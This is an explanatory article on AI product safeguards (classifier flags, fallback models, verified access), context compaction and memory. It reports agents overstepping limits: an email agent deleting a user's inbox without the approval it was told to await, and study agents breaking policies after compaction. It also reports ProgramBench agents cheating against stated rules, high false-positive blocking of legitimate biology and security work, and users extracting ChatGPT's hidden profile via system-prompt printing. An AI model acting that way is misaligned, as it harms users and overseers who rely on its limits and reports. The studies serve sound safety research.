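A flag rate counts harmful requests as well as false positives. To find the false positive rate in biology, a provider would have to divide the number of harmless biology requests it flagged by the number of harmless biology requests it received. Anthropic's 85% cut in biology fallbacks, in which a less capable model takes over a flagged request, is a relative figure. Without the starting rate, a biologist can't use it to estimate how often to expect a false alarm.

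## What happens when a classifier flags a request?

How badly a false alarm affects the user depends on what the product does after the flag. It can refuse, give a limited answer, pause the work or fall back to a less capable model. Later, the provider can also have someone review the conversation or restrict the account.

### Refusals, limited answers and pauses

OpenAI shows two responses to a user who asks GPT-5.5 for a working demonstration of a published software flaw in order to test a repair. In one, the product displays only a notice that it flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk, with a suggestion to rephrase the request or apply for verified access. In the other, the model declines to write the attack code but offers to help with a safe, defensive version.

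A limited answer gives a legitimate user some help, but it depends on the core model's judgement because a classifier can't write a safer reply. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at answering unsafe requests safely and at not refusing harmless ones.

A pause makes most sense when the model is working as an agent, carrying out a long task with tools and little supervision. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, the user may have to review the flagged action. Through the API, the task stops, perhaps because there may be nobody to ask.

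Action against an account usually follows a pattern of behaviour. In Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said the company removes users who consistently try to jailbreak its models. A provider can also restrict an account without closing it. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests and has its monitoring systems examine more context. OpenAI also uses human review for some escalated accounts, but human review is too slow to decide whether a waiting user gets an answer.

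### Fallback in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's API used to end the answer when a classifier flagged it, and in 2025 Anthropic advised developers to then reset the conversation. Fable 5, released in June 2026, introduced fallback alongside new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier language models, and distillation (training another model on Claude's output). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the new classifiers supplement the older ones for chemical and biological weapons.

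The table shows the categories that the API reports, using Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*.

| Category in the API | What it covers | What takes over from Fable 5 | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| cyber | Exploits, malware and attack tools | Opus 4.8 | No |
| bio | Dangerous laboratory methods and much dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Yes |
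| frontier_llm | Some work on building competing AI models | An Opus model | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning | No recommended model | Yes |
| general_harms | Other breaches of the usage policy | Not specified | No |

At launch, Opus 4.8 handled flagged requests in both cybersecurity and biology. Flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to serious risk. Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. One likely reason is that Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity classifiers and also falls back to Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes.

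Switching to a weaker model doesn't protect against distillation in the same way, because the weaker model's reasoning may also be worth copying. Opus 5 blocks distillation attempts outright. For Fable 5, the help page lists them among the requests that may be passed to a fallback model, while the developer guide recommends no fallback model and tells developers to change the prompt.

In Anthropic's apps, Claude reruns a blocked request on an Opus model and tells the user which model answered. Users can turn off automatic reruns in the settings. If they do, a flag pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to the less capable Opus model. Opus has safeguards too, so it may also block the request.

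Developers who use the API have to set up fallback themselves. Without it, they get a response with the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category and a short explanation. This counts as a successful response, so developers who monitor only for errors will not notice it. *Claude Fable 5.1*, AWS's documentation for the next version, warns that refusal rates are materially higher than on previous Claude models.

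A developer can let Anthropic choose the fallback model for each category or list up to three models to try in order, which lets a company use only models it has tested. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted fallbacks for Fable 5. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal.

### A block before or during the answer

If the classifier blocks a request before Fable 5 has produced any output, the second model writes the whole answer. The user waits a little longer for the first words, because the failed attempt took time.

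A block is more complicated when it comes partway through an answer. Suppose Fable 5 has written three paragraphs when a classifier flags the exchange. If the developer streams answers, the user already has those paragraphs. The API keeps them, marks the point where the models change, and has Opus continue from the last word. Opus receives the three paragraphs but not Fable 5's thinking or any unfinished tool call, so it may have to complete an argument without the reasoning behind it.

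If the developer isn't streaming, nobody has seen the three paragraphs. The API leaves them out of the response, and Opus answers from the beginning without using them. The developer still pays for them. If there is no fallback, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial answer.

### Why later turns stay with the second model

The classifiers recheck the conversation at every turn, so a flagged message would probably trigger another flag if the user returned to Fable 5 for the next question. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation therefore stays on Opus until the user changes the model manually. Anthropic says that editing the earlier message before retrying often helps.

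The API does something similar, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. It records which model took over and sends later turns straight to that model for about an hour, as long as the developer's requests still include fallback. This avoids paying for an attempt that would predictably fail. The record contains a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the conversation, not the messages themselves.

One false alarm can therefore affect many harmless turns. Suppose the classifiers flag 0.5% of requests at random, a conversation has 20 turns, and the second model handles every turn from the first flag onwards. The chance that it answers turn *k* is 1 − 0.995^*k*, so its average share of the turns is

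(1/20) · Σ (1 − 0.995^*k*), summed over *k* = 1 to 20, ≈ 5.1%

This is about ten times the flag rate. In real traffic, flags probably cluster in conversations about sensitive subjects. That would make the increase smaller, because a conversation can switch only once, no matter how many of its messages would trigger a flag.

Dividing a large task among several agents can limit the effect of a flag. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), when a subagent in Claude Code triggers a flag, only that subagent moves to Opus, and the rest of the session continues on Fable 5. But developers who build their own agents have to configure fallback for each one. Otherwise, a subagent's request may end in a refusal even though the main agent has a fallback.

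### How Anthropic charges for blocked requests

At launch, Anthropic did not charge for the input when it blocked a request before producing any output. It now charges for such blocks in biology, frontier model development and distillation, to discourage people from testing the safeguards at scale, but not in cybersecurity. When it blocks a request partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the text already written, whatever the category. Anthropic charges separately for the second model's answer.

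Anthropic justifies the charges by saying it measures few false positives in these categories. The rate could still be high, because few people ask about virology or toxicology. On its help page, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that these categories have its lowest false positive rates, but it doesn't publish the rates there. A biologist may therefore pay for a request that was wrongly flagged and pay again to get it answered.

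Changing models would also normally make a long conversation more expensive, because the second model has to build its own cache of the earlier text. According to Bricken and colleagues, writing a short-lived cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading one costs 10% of that normal price. Switching models in a 50,000-token conversation would therefore cost as much as 62,500 ordinary input tokens. Anthropic credits the difference, which reduces the cost to the equivalent of 5,000 tokens.

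### Why did Anthropic block almost all biology?

Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help with biological weapons. It also found that harmful and beneficial research can look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also points out that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

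The system card describes an exercise that supports the concern. Six teams, each with a biologist and an expert in language models, planned a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. They used Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model without these safeguards. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with plant-disease specialists. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the result suggests that the model can make up for some missing expertise.

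Anthropic concluded that the model did not meet its threshold for substituting for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Building a precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so Anthropic launched with a very broad one and let everyone else use the model in the meantime. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" caused a switch to Opus in launch week. The same question soon got a normal answer.

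In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the classifier. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised text and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests across its products, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

The biggest gains should be in clinical work and in everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, so Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development.

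The 85% figure also doesn't show how much the change weakened protection. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but the announcement gives no detection rate for either version. Some of the 85% reduction reflects greater accuracy, because the new classifier distinguishes better between similar requests, but some comes from a deliberate decision to allow more content.

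### Later changes to the cybersecurity classifier

Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has cybersecurity safeguards that wrongly block 60% fewer requests, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though it still may not write exploits for them.

The system card for Fable 5.1 says that Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at cybersecurity. The two statements are compatible because the card defines a false positive as a use the classifier "is not intended to block", which excludes harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose as a precaution. A security worker therefore can't conclude from the 60% figure that Fable 5.1 blocks 60% fewer harmless requests. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.1's classifiers are still more likely to trigger than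 those of Opus 5. The announcement about biology uses "false positive" differently, to include harmless requests inside the safety margin.

### How often does fallback happen?

Anthropic estimated in the first version of the Fable 5 system card that its safeguard for frontier model development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic at first planned to apply this safeguard without telling the user. The estimate, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, excludes the much broader safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

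How often the safeguards intervene depends strongly on the task. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that Fable 5 fell back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

Those flags came after an average of 27 turns, so Fable 5 often did part of the work before Opus 4.8 took over. Anthropic still describes Fable 5's performance on cybersecurity tasks as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. It bases this on how consistently the classifiers triggered, and doesn't report separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5. The claim is plausible for long tasks, but scores with fallback switched on would be better evidence.

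### Rerouting and verified access at OpenAI

OpenAI used fallback before Anthropic did. When it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it sent requests that its monitors flagged as high-risk to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that affected users could regain access to the newer model by joining a verification programme. OpenAI said it planned to check single requests rather than whole accounts in most cases, so that a false alarm about one request would no longer restrict a user's other work.

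OpenAI's verified-access programme for cybersecurity is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red. By November 2026, OpenAI listed these rules for some of its models:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
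| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking repairs. Individuals can apply if they are at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. Red also covers authorised attacks on a company's own systems, and only approved organisations can apply.

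Approval leaves some safeguards in place, and users have to switch Daybreak on for their requests. They may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and a company can't pass its access on to its customers. An independent security researcher with Blue access gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from the newer GPT-6.2 models.

For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted service after checking their safety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

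### Verified access at Anthropic

Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for security teams and a Life Sciences Verification Program for research organisations. In October 2026, its help page still said the cybersecurity programme did not include Opus 5.5. By mid-November, security teams could apply for advanced capabilities on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and the new Mythos 5.2. Life scientists could also apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

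Verified users give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse, which could be a problem for a hospital or security company with confidential material. Eligible cybersecurity customers who already have a zero-retention agreement can keep that agreement for now.

### Is fallback better than refusal?

An ordinary user loses much less from a false alarm when the product falls back to a second model instead of refusing. A mistaken refusal deprives the user of the full value of the first model's answer, while a mistaken fallback loses them only the difference in value between the two models' answers. If the second answer is worth 90% as much as the first, users lose about as much from ten mistaken fallbacks as from one mistaken refusal. This helps explain why Anthropic could launch with such broad classifiers. The advantage is smaller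 if the second model then handles the rest of a long conversation.

The second model's value depends heavily on the task, as Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show. Both models had their safeguards off in these tests:

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known software vulnerabilities (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Turning browser crashes into working exploits (Firefox 147) | 88.4% | 8.8% |

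When Opus 4.8 takes over a flagged request, the switch makes little difference to a security worker who wants to confirm a known flaw. But someone with permission to build an exploit loses nearly all the useful help, and Opus 4.8's own safeguards may reduce it further. For that person, fallback is barely better than refusal, and verified access matters much more.

In biology, too, a doctor asking about a test result will probably get a good answer from Opus 5, while a virologist may need the help with long research tasks that Anthropic reserves for verified users. The Life Sciences Verification Program accepts organisations, so an independent researcher may be unable to get that help from Anthropic's most capable models.

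Developers may sometimes prefer a refusal. For example, a medical software company that has tested its product only with Fable 5 may not want another model to finish an answer. Researchers who measure Fable 5's ability can let Opus 4.8 answer the blocked questions or count them as failures. Neither score measures the core model alone, because the first measures the whole product and the safeguards lower the second.

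## How is a long conversation compressed so that it can continue?

A product resends the whole conversation to the core model at every turn, so the input keeps growing even when each new message is short. In *Automatic context compaction*, a worked example from Anthropic (Navid, 2025), Claude processes five customer-support tickets with a set of tools, and the input grows from 1,732 tokens in the first turn to 10,642 in the seventeenth.

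If the first turn has *s* tokens of input and each later turn adds *d*, the total input over *n* turns is

*n* · *s* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The support agent adds about 557 tokens per turn, which gives a total input of about 105,000 tokens, close to the actual 109,269. Twice as many turns would take about three and a half times as much input. The context window only has to hold the input for the latest turn, but at this pace a 200,000-token window would still fill up after roughly 100 tickets. Coding agents fill it much faster. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that runs on some long coding tests produce several hundred thousand tokens each on average.

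Context rot can make it worth shortening a conversation well before the window is full. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes it as a second, softer pressure on agents, after the hard limit of the window. Earlier research cited by Salle and colleagues found that models tend to underuse information in the middle of a long input, and that quality falls even when the input contains everything they need. Anthropic recommends compaction to reduce context rot as well as to save space.

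### How compaction works

Software counts the tokens in the conversation and starts compaction when the count *ℓ* reaches a share *α* of the context window *L*:

*ℓ* ≥ *α* · *L*

*Compaction*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to a testing tool, gives 0.9 as the default for *α*, the fraction of the context window at which compaction starts. With a 200,000-token window, compaction would start at 180,000 tokens. The trigger has to be below the limit because the model must read the conversation to summarise it.

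Anthropic's *Compaction overview* compares two ways for developers to trigger compaction. The API can compact a conversation automatically when it reaches a set number of tokens, or the developer can request a summary at any time, such as when the agent finishes a ticket. Anthropic recommends requesting summaries wherever that option is available. These requests can also run in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait.

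The model then receives the conversation with an instruction to summarise it. The default prompt, printed in an earlier version of Anthropic's *Compaction* documentation, states that the summary will replace the history and tells the model to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The prompt doesn't mention the user's standing instructions, though developers can substitute their own prompt. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work with compaction, uses a prompt that asks for a "handoff summary for another agent" and lists constraints among the things to include.

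Products differ in what they keep word for word. Salle and colleagues' standard setup keeps only the system prompt and the summary. *RECAP* also keeps the original task and the agent's last action with its result. Anthropic lets developers keep the most recent turns, so the summary covers only the older ones. A sample response from OpenAI keeps the user's original request in full beside the compressed material.

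To continue the conversation, the developer sends the summary in place of the messages it covers, followed by the next message. Anthropic returns the summary as readable text, so the developer can check it for missing instructions. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and is not meant for people to read.

Some losses come from the software rather than the summary. OpenAI's automatic compaction keeps the description of a tool added mid-conversation, but if the developer triggers compaction explicitly, the description is lost and the developer has to supply it again. In the earlier version of Anthropic's system, the model occasionally called a tool instead of summarising, and the summary came back empty.

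### Which model writes the summary?

At Anthropic, the core model writes the summary. In Navid's example, the compaction request goes to the same model with the same system prompt, tools and messages. According to the earlier documentation, developers can't choose a cheaper model for the job. One probable advantage is that the core model already has a cache of the conversation, which another model would have to build.

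OpenAI's guide is less explicit about which model writes the summary. Developers name a model in the compaction request, and the guide refers to settings that apply "while the model produces the summary", which suggests that the named model writes it.

Other products allow a separate model to summarise the conversation. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* recommends a smaller one and gives an example in which Claude Haiku 4.5 summarises for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the smaller model has a smaller context window, compaction has to start earlier. The choice of summariser can also affect how well the main model works afterwards. In Salle and colleagues' tests, summaries by Haiku 4.5 did not measurably hurt Claude Opus 4.6 but lowered the scores of two OpenAI models on one benchmark.

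### What two summaries kept

Navid ran the support agent again, this time compacting the conversation whenever the input passed 5,000 tokens, a threshold he set very low for the demonstration. Compaction happened twice, each time replacing 15 messages with one summary. The second summary had to cover two more finished tickets and one the agent had just opened, and it omitted some details included in the first.

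| Detail | First summary | Second summary |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking number in the first ticket | Kept | Lost |
| Names of the ordered and delivered products in the second ticket | Kept | Lost |
| Order number in the second ticket | Kept | Kept |
| Time a refund takes | Kept | Lost |
| List of teams that can receive tickets | Kept | Kept |

These losses did no harm because the agent had already finished both tickets. But if the first customer had written back, the agent would have had to look up the tracking number again.

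Total token use fell by 34%, from 113,507 to 75,083. This compares only one run of each kind, and the runs used different tickets. The cost saving could also be smaller, because caching already makes repeated input cheap and the summaries added output tokens.

### Other ways to free space

A product can delete old tool results instead of summarising the conversation. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes this as a good fit for agents that use tools heavily, and says that by default, clearing starts at 100,000 input tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses. The record of tool calls remains, so the model can repeat a search if it needs the result again. The user's messages, including any instructions, stay unchanged. The method saves little in a conversation without tools. Removing earlier text also breaks the cache, so developers can set a minimum amount that makes clearing worthwhile.

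The model can also write notes to a file before compaction. When a memory tool is available, the UK AI Security Institute's tool warns the model to save important material. Salle and colleagues tested a more thorough version, in which the software saves the entire history to a file and the summary includes the file's location. Nothing is permanently lost, but this did no better than an ordinary summary on their benchmarks.

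Retrieval on demand keeps old text in storage, where the model can search it. MemGPT, a 2023 system from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, combined this with recursive summarisation, an older technique that updates a running summary with each new stretch of text. MemGPT treated the context window like a computer's fast memory and outside storage like its disk. When the window filled up, the software moved old messages to storage and updated the summary to cover them, and the model could call functions to search the originals.

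Files and retrieval work best when something in the conversation indicates what to look for. A customer's question about an order, for example, prompts a search for the order number. But nothing in particular prompts the model to search for an instruction not to delete anything once that instruction has left its context window.

### How small losses add up

Suppose each compaction keeps a given detail with probability 0.95. If the compactions are independent, the detail survives ten of them with probability

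0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

After about 14 compactions, a detail from the original messages is more likely to have been lost than kept. A lost detail normally stays lost, because each summary after the first is based on the previous summary and not on the original messages.

In real compactions, a detail that survived one summary has a better chance of surviving the next, because it is probably one that the model treats as important. Suppose half the details always survive and the other half survive each compaction with probability 0.9. An average of 95% survive the first compaction, and about 67% remain after ten, compared with about 60% if every detail had an independent 0.95 chance of surviving each time.

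Salle and colleagues measured how rules are lost over repeated summaries on ProgramBench, a test in which an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The first message contains three rules against cheating: the agent may not copy the original program, use the internet, or wrap the original inside its own version. The summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Another model then checked whether each summary included the rules.

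On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. The first compaction therefore kept 69% of the rules, and each of the next nine kept an average of about 93% of those remaining. The 93% figure is only approximate because models that compact more often make up more of the later data. A typical summary by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

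Compacting a conversation earlier gives the model less text to summarise each time, but it also means more compactions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that summaries kept up to about 90% of instructions in one set of 10,000-token conversations, and a smaller share as the conversations grew. If each compaction independently kept 90% of the instructions, only about 35% would remain after ten, so frequent compaction might not help overall.

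### Which instructions disappear?

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which a person had worked with Claude Code. They used a language model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and another to check whether the next summary contained them. The summaries dropped 19% overall, but the rate depended strongly on the kind of constraint:

| Kind of constraint | Share dropped |
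|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to do the work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

When a second model from a different family judged the same summaries, the overall loss was 24.5%, so the exact rate is uncertain. Salle and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a rule about how to do it. Lost information about what to build is also easier to recover, because the agent can look at the files it has already written.

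Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses. They placed an instruction that applied "for the rest of this session" in the first message of conversations of about 100,000 tokens, covering chat, tool use and research. The compaction methods they tested kept 17% of the instructions on average. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on conversations of 220,000 tokens, kept from 6.7% to 98% of them, depending on the type of conversation and the prompt.

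The 17% is probably too pessimistic for a commercial assistant. Two of the methods did not use a language model to write a summary, and kept none of the instructions. Most of the others used fairly small open models. The chat conversations were also artificial, each made by joining about 128 unrelated ones, so a summariser could easily treat an instruction at the start as out of date. But Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in reports of software problems, and no method kept more than 28.6% of those.

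### When an agent acts without permission

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to go through her email. Her post, which Willison quotes, says she told it to suggest what to archive or delete but not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. She wrote that "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction", and the agent began deleting her email.

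Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it reportedly tried to delete emails. Both rely on Yue's account of what happened and why. Compaction may plausibly explain why the agent started, but not why it continued after she repeatedly told it to stop.

Wang and colleagues recreated the first part of the incident with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent had to suggest deletions and wait for approval. The software compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens, then sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

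The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%). These percentages are less precise than they would be with 100 independent sessions, because the sessions came from 20 random starting points, each used with five versions of the follow-up message.

In a larger study with similar results, *Governance Decay*, Shiyang Chen (2026) tested seven models in 1,323 episodes. Compaction raised the rate of rule violations from 0% to 30%. Models broke none of the rules that remained in the summary and 38% of those it omitted. The increase was 8.3 times as large for an organisation's own policies as for basic safety norms. One likely reason is that models learn general safety norms in training, whereas a company's rule about who must approve a refund exists only in the context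 window.

Losing a rule during compaction does not always explain why an agent breaks it. In Salle and colleagues' ProgramBench runs, cheating began before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context window. They suggest that breaking a rule could even lead to its loss, since an agent that is already breaking it may be less likely to repeat it in a summary.

### Keeping instructions out of the summary

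A developer can protect permanent rules by putting them in the system prompt, which stays in place during compaction in setups such as that of Salle and colleagues. This doesn't protect instructions that users give during the conversation.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a separate step that extracts the user's constraints and attaches them to the finished summary. This step kept over 90% of the instructions in all three types of conversation. Simply telling the summariser to look for constraints kept fewer than 40% in the chat conversations. Chen tested a similar method that copies the rules word for word into the new context. It took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0%, although Chen also reports cases where it fails.

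Restoring the instruction was less effective in the inbox experiment. When the first message after compaction repeated it, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. One reason may be that a summary can change the task as well as drop the instruction. In one session, the user had asked for suggestions about what to delete, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. Repeating the instruction leaves that mistake in the context, where the two conflict.

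## How does a product remember a user between conversations?

Chatting with a language model does not change its weights, so a new conversation includes nothing from earlier ones unless software adds it to the context window. A memory feature does this by storing text about the user and adding it to the core model's context window in later conversations. Compaction, by contrast, keeps a single long conversation going.

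A memory feature has to write memories, revise them when circumstances change, and select which ones the core model sees in each conversation. For example, if a user mentions in May that she is flying to Singapore in July, the product might save a note about the trip. By August, it should have revised the note to say that the trip is over. When she asks for help with a spreadsheet, it should leave the note out of what the core model sees.

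### ChatGPT's saved memories

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users in February 2024 (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024). By September, free and paying users had it. They could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for the child's birthday card.

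According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2026 announcement of a newer system, ChatGPT's earlier system saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. Anything it did not save was unavailable in later conversations.

Revision was mostly up to the user. A saved memory stays until someone deletes it, as OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains, so the list gradually goes out of date. Suppose each fact has a 3% chance per month of ceasing to be true. After *n* months, the share that is still true is

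0.97^*n*

which is 69% after one year and 48% after two.

Saved memories could also contradict one another. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes OpenAI's example of a user with one memory about training for a marathon and another about a sprained ankle. The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the list, because each new memory can conflict with any earlier one. A list of 20 memories contains 190 pairs, and a list of 100 contains 4,950.

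### The background profile of 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process to ChatGPT that it calls dreaming. It writes a memory synthesised from the user's past chats, which can include things the user never asked ChatGPT to remember. Paying users got it first, and in June free users got a lighter version that covered only recent conversations. OpenAI also kept the saved memories, because it did not consider the first version of dreaming good enough to work alone.

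Users could not open the new profile and read it. Two outsiders got a view of it by asking ChatGPT to print parts of its system prompt. One was Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, who describes what he found in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*. His main account contained:

- his saved memories, with dates
- 15 notes on how he likes answers to be written
- 8 summaries of topics he had discussed
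- 14 facts about him, such as his name, city and profession
- about 40 recent conversations, with his own messages but not ChatGPT's replies
- technical details, such as his screen size and how often he used ChatGPT

ChatGPT did not seem to search older conversations. Rehberger asked about three specific subjects he had discussed about a year earlier, and ChatGPT had no record of them. If he is right, most of what to remember was selected when the background process wrote the profile, before the user asked the next question.

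Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, printed his own profile in the same way. It described his interest in databases, his cooking and his fondness for pelicans, and listed 25% of his recent messages as good interactions and 7% as bad. It also wrongly listed him as active on eight of the last seven days.

The model generated these printouts, so they may contain mistakes. Rehberger's included three "memory-wipe events" that never happened, and ChatGPT sometimes moved entries from one section to another. Willison's printout does not independently confirm the section headings, because his prompt supplied them. But the specific and largely accurate details about each man are good evidence that ChatGPT had a profile of this kind. Neither printout shows how the 2026 system works.

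Parts of the profile seem to have been months old. Several of the entries Willison published in May 2025 cite conversations only from June to October 2024. The section for personal facts read "Nothing yet" on an account that Rehberger had hardly used until three or four weeks earlier.

Many of Rehberger's entries had a confidence label, and every label he saw said "high". A label that never varies can't help the core model decide which entries to trust. Even a fairly accurate process will make some mistakes in a profile of this size. If each of his 37 notes, summaries and facts had an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error would be

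1 − 0.98³⁷ ≈ 53%

### A correct memory in the wrong place

Willison gave ChatGPT a photograph of his dog and asked it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. The picture it returned included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", his town. When he asked why, ChatGPT said the sign suited the setting and he had mentioned the town before. A model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence of what caused it, but the town was in his profile and he had not mentioned it in the request.

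The product had selected a true fact that had nothing to do with the task, so correcting the profile would not have helped. The same fact spoiled an experiment in which Willison asked a model to work out where a photograph was taken. He had to start again when he realised that his location could have come from earlier chats.

False inferences arise when the product writes the memory. Suppose a man asks several questions about insulin on behalf of his father, and the background process records that the man has diabetes. The product may then tailor later answers about food or travel to a condition he doesn't have. Amanda Caswell argues in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that such an assumption is harder to catch than a mistake in something the user said, because the user never wrote it and may not know it is there.

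| Error | Example | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| False inference | The profile gives the user his father's illness | Writing |
| Staleness | The product recommends restaurants in a city the user has left | Revising |
| Contradiction | The user is both training for a marathon and injured | Revising |
| Irrelevant use | The user's home town appears in a picture of a dog | Selecting |

### The synthesised memory of June 2026

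In June 2026, OpenAI released a new version of dreaming, the first it considered able to work without the list of saved memories. Paying users in the United States got it first. The background process now updates memories as time passes, so it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip ends. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user who is back home in California asks for takeaway food. ChatGPT suggests places in Singapore when it uses the outdated memory, and restaurants near the user's home when it uses the revised one.

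A note about a trip with a known date is the easiest to keep current, because the date shows when the trip is over. The process can also use later conversations to update a note after a user moves house. Some memories will still go stale because the user never mentions a change and it appears in no other source the process can read.

OpenAI judges the system by three aims, each with its own kind of test:

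| Aim | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Carry useful context forward | The user asks for equipment that fits "my photography setup", which an earlier chat described |
| Follow preferences and constraints | A vegetarian asks for meal ideas without mentioning meat |
| Stay current | The right answer depends on how much time has passed |

It compared the new system with the saved memories of 2024 and with the 2025 combination of saved memories and dreaming. It reports that the new system recalls facts and applies preferences better, and describes the gain in staying current as substantial.

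OpenAI ran these tests itself and did not say in its announcement whether all three versions used the same core model. If they didn't, a better core model may account for some of the improvement. The tests also mostly measure whether the product uses a memory when it helps, so a product could score well and still put Half Moon Bay in pictures of dogs. The second aim does cover explicit requests not to bring up a subject again.

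Outsiders can't easily check the results with their own accounts, because each account has a different history. Rehberger points out that one user may be unable to reproduce another user's answer. A fairer outside test would give new accounts the same scripted conversations, change some of the facts partway through and wait for the background process to run. It would also include questions that should be answered without memory.

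### What does a background profile cost?

OpenAI says it cut the compute needed to serve dreaming to free users by a factor of about five. This made it practical to offer them the feature and to give Plus and Pro subscribers more memory. The announcement includes the reduction but not the amount of compute used.

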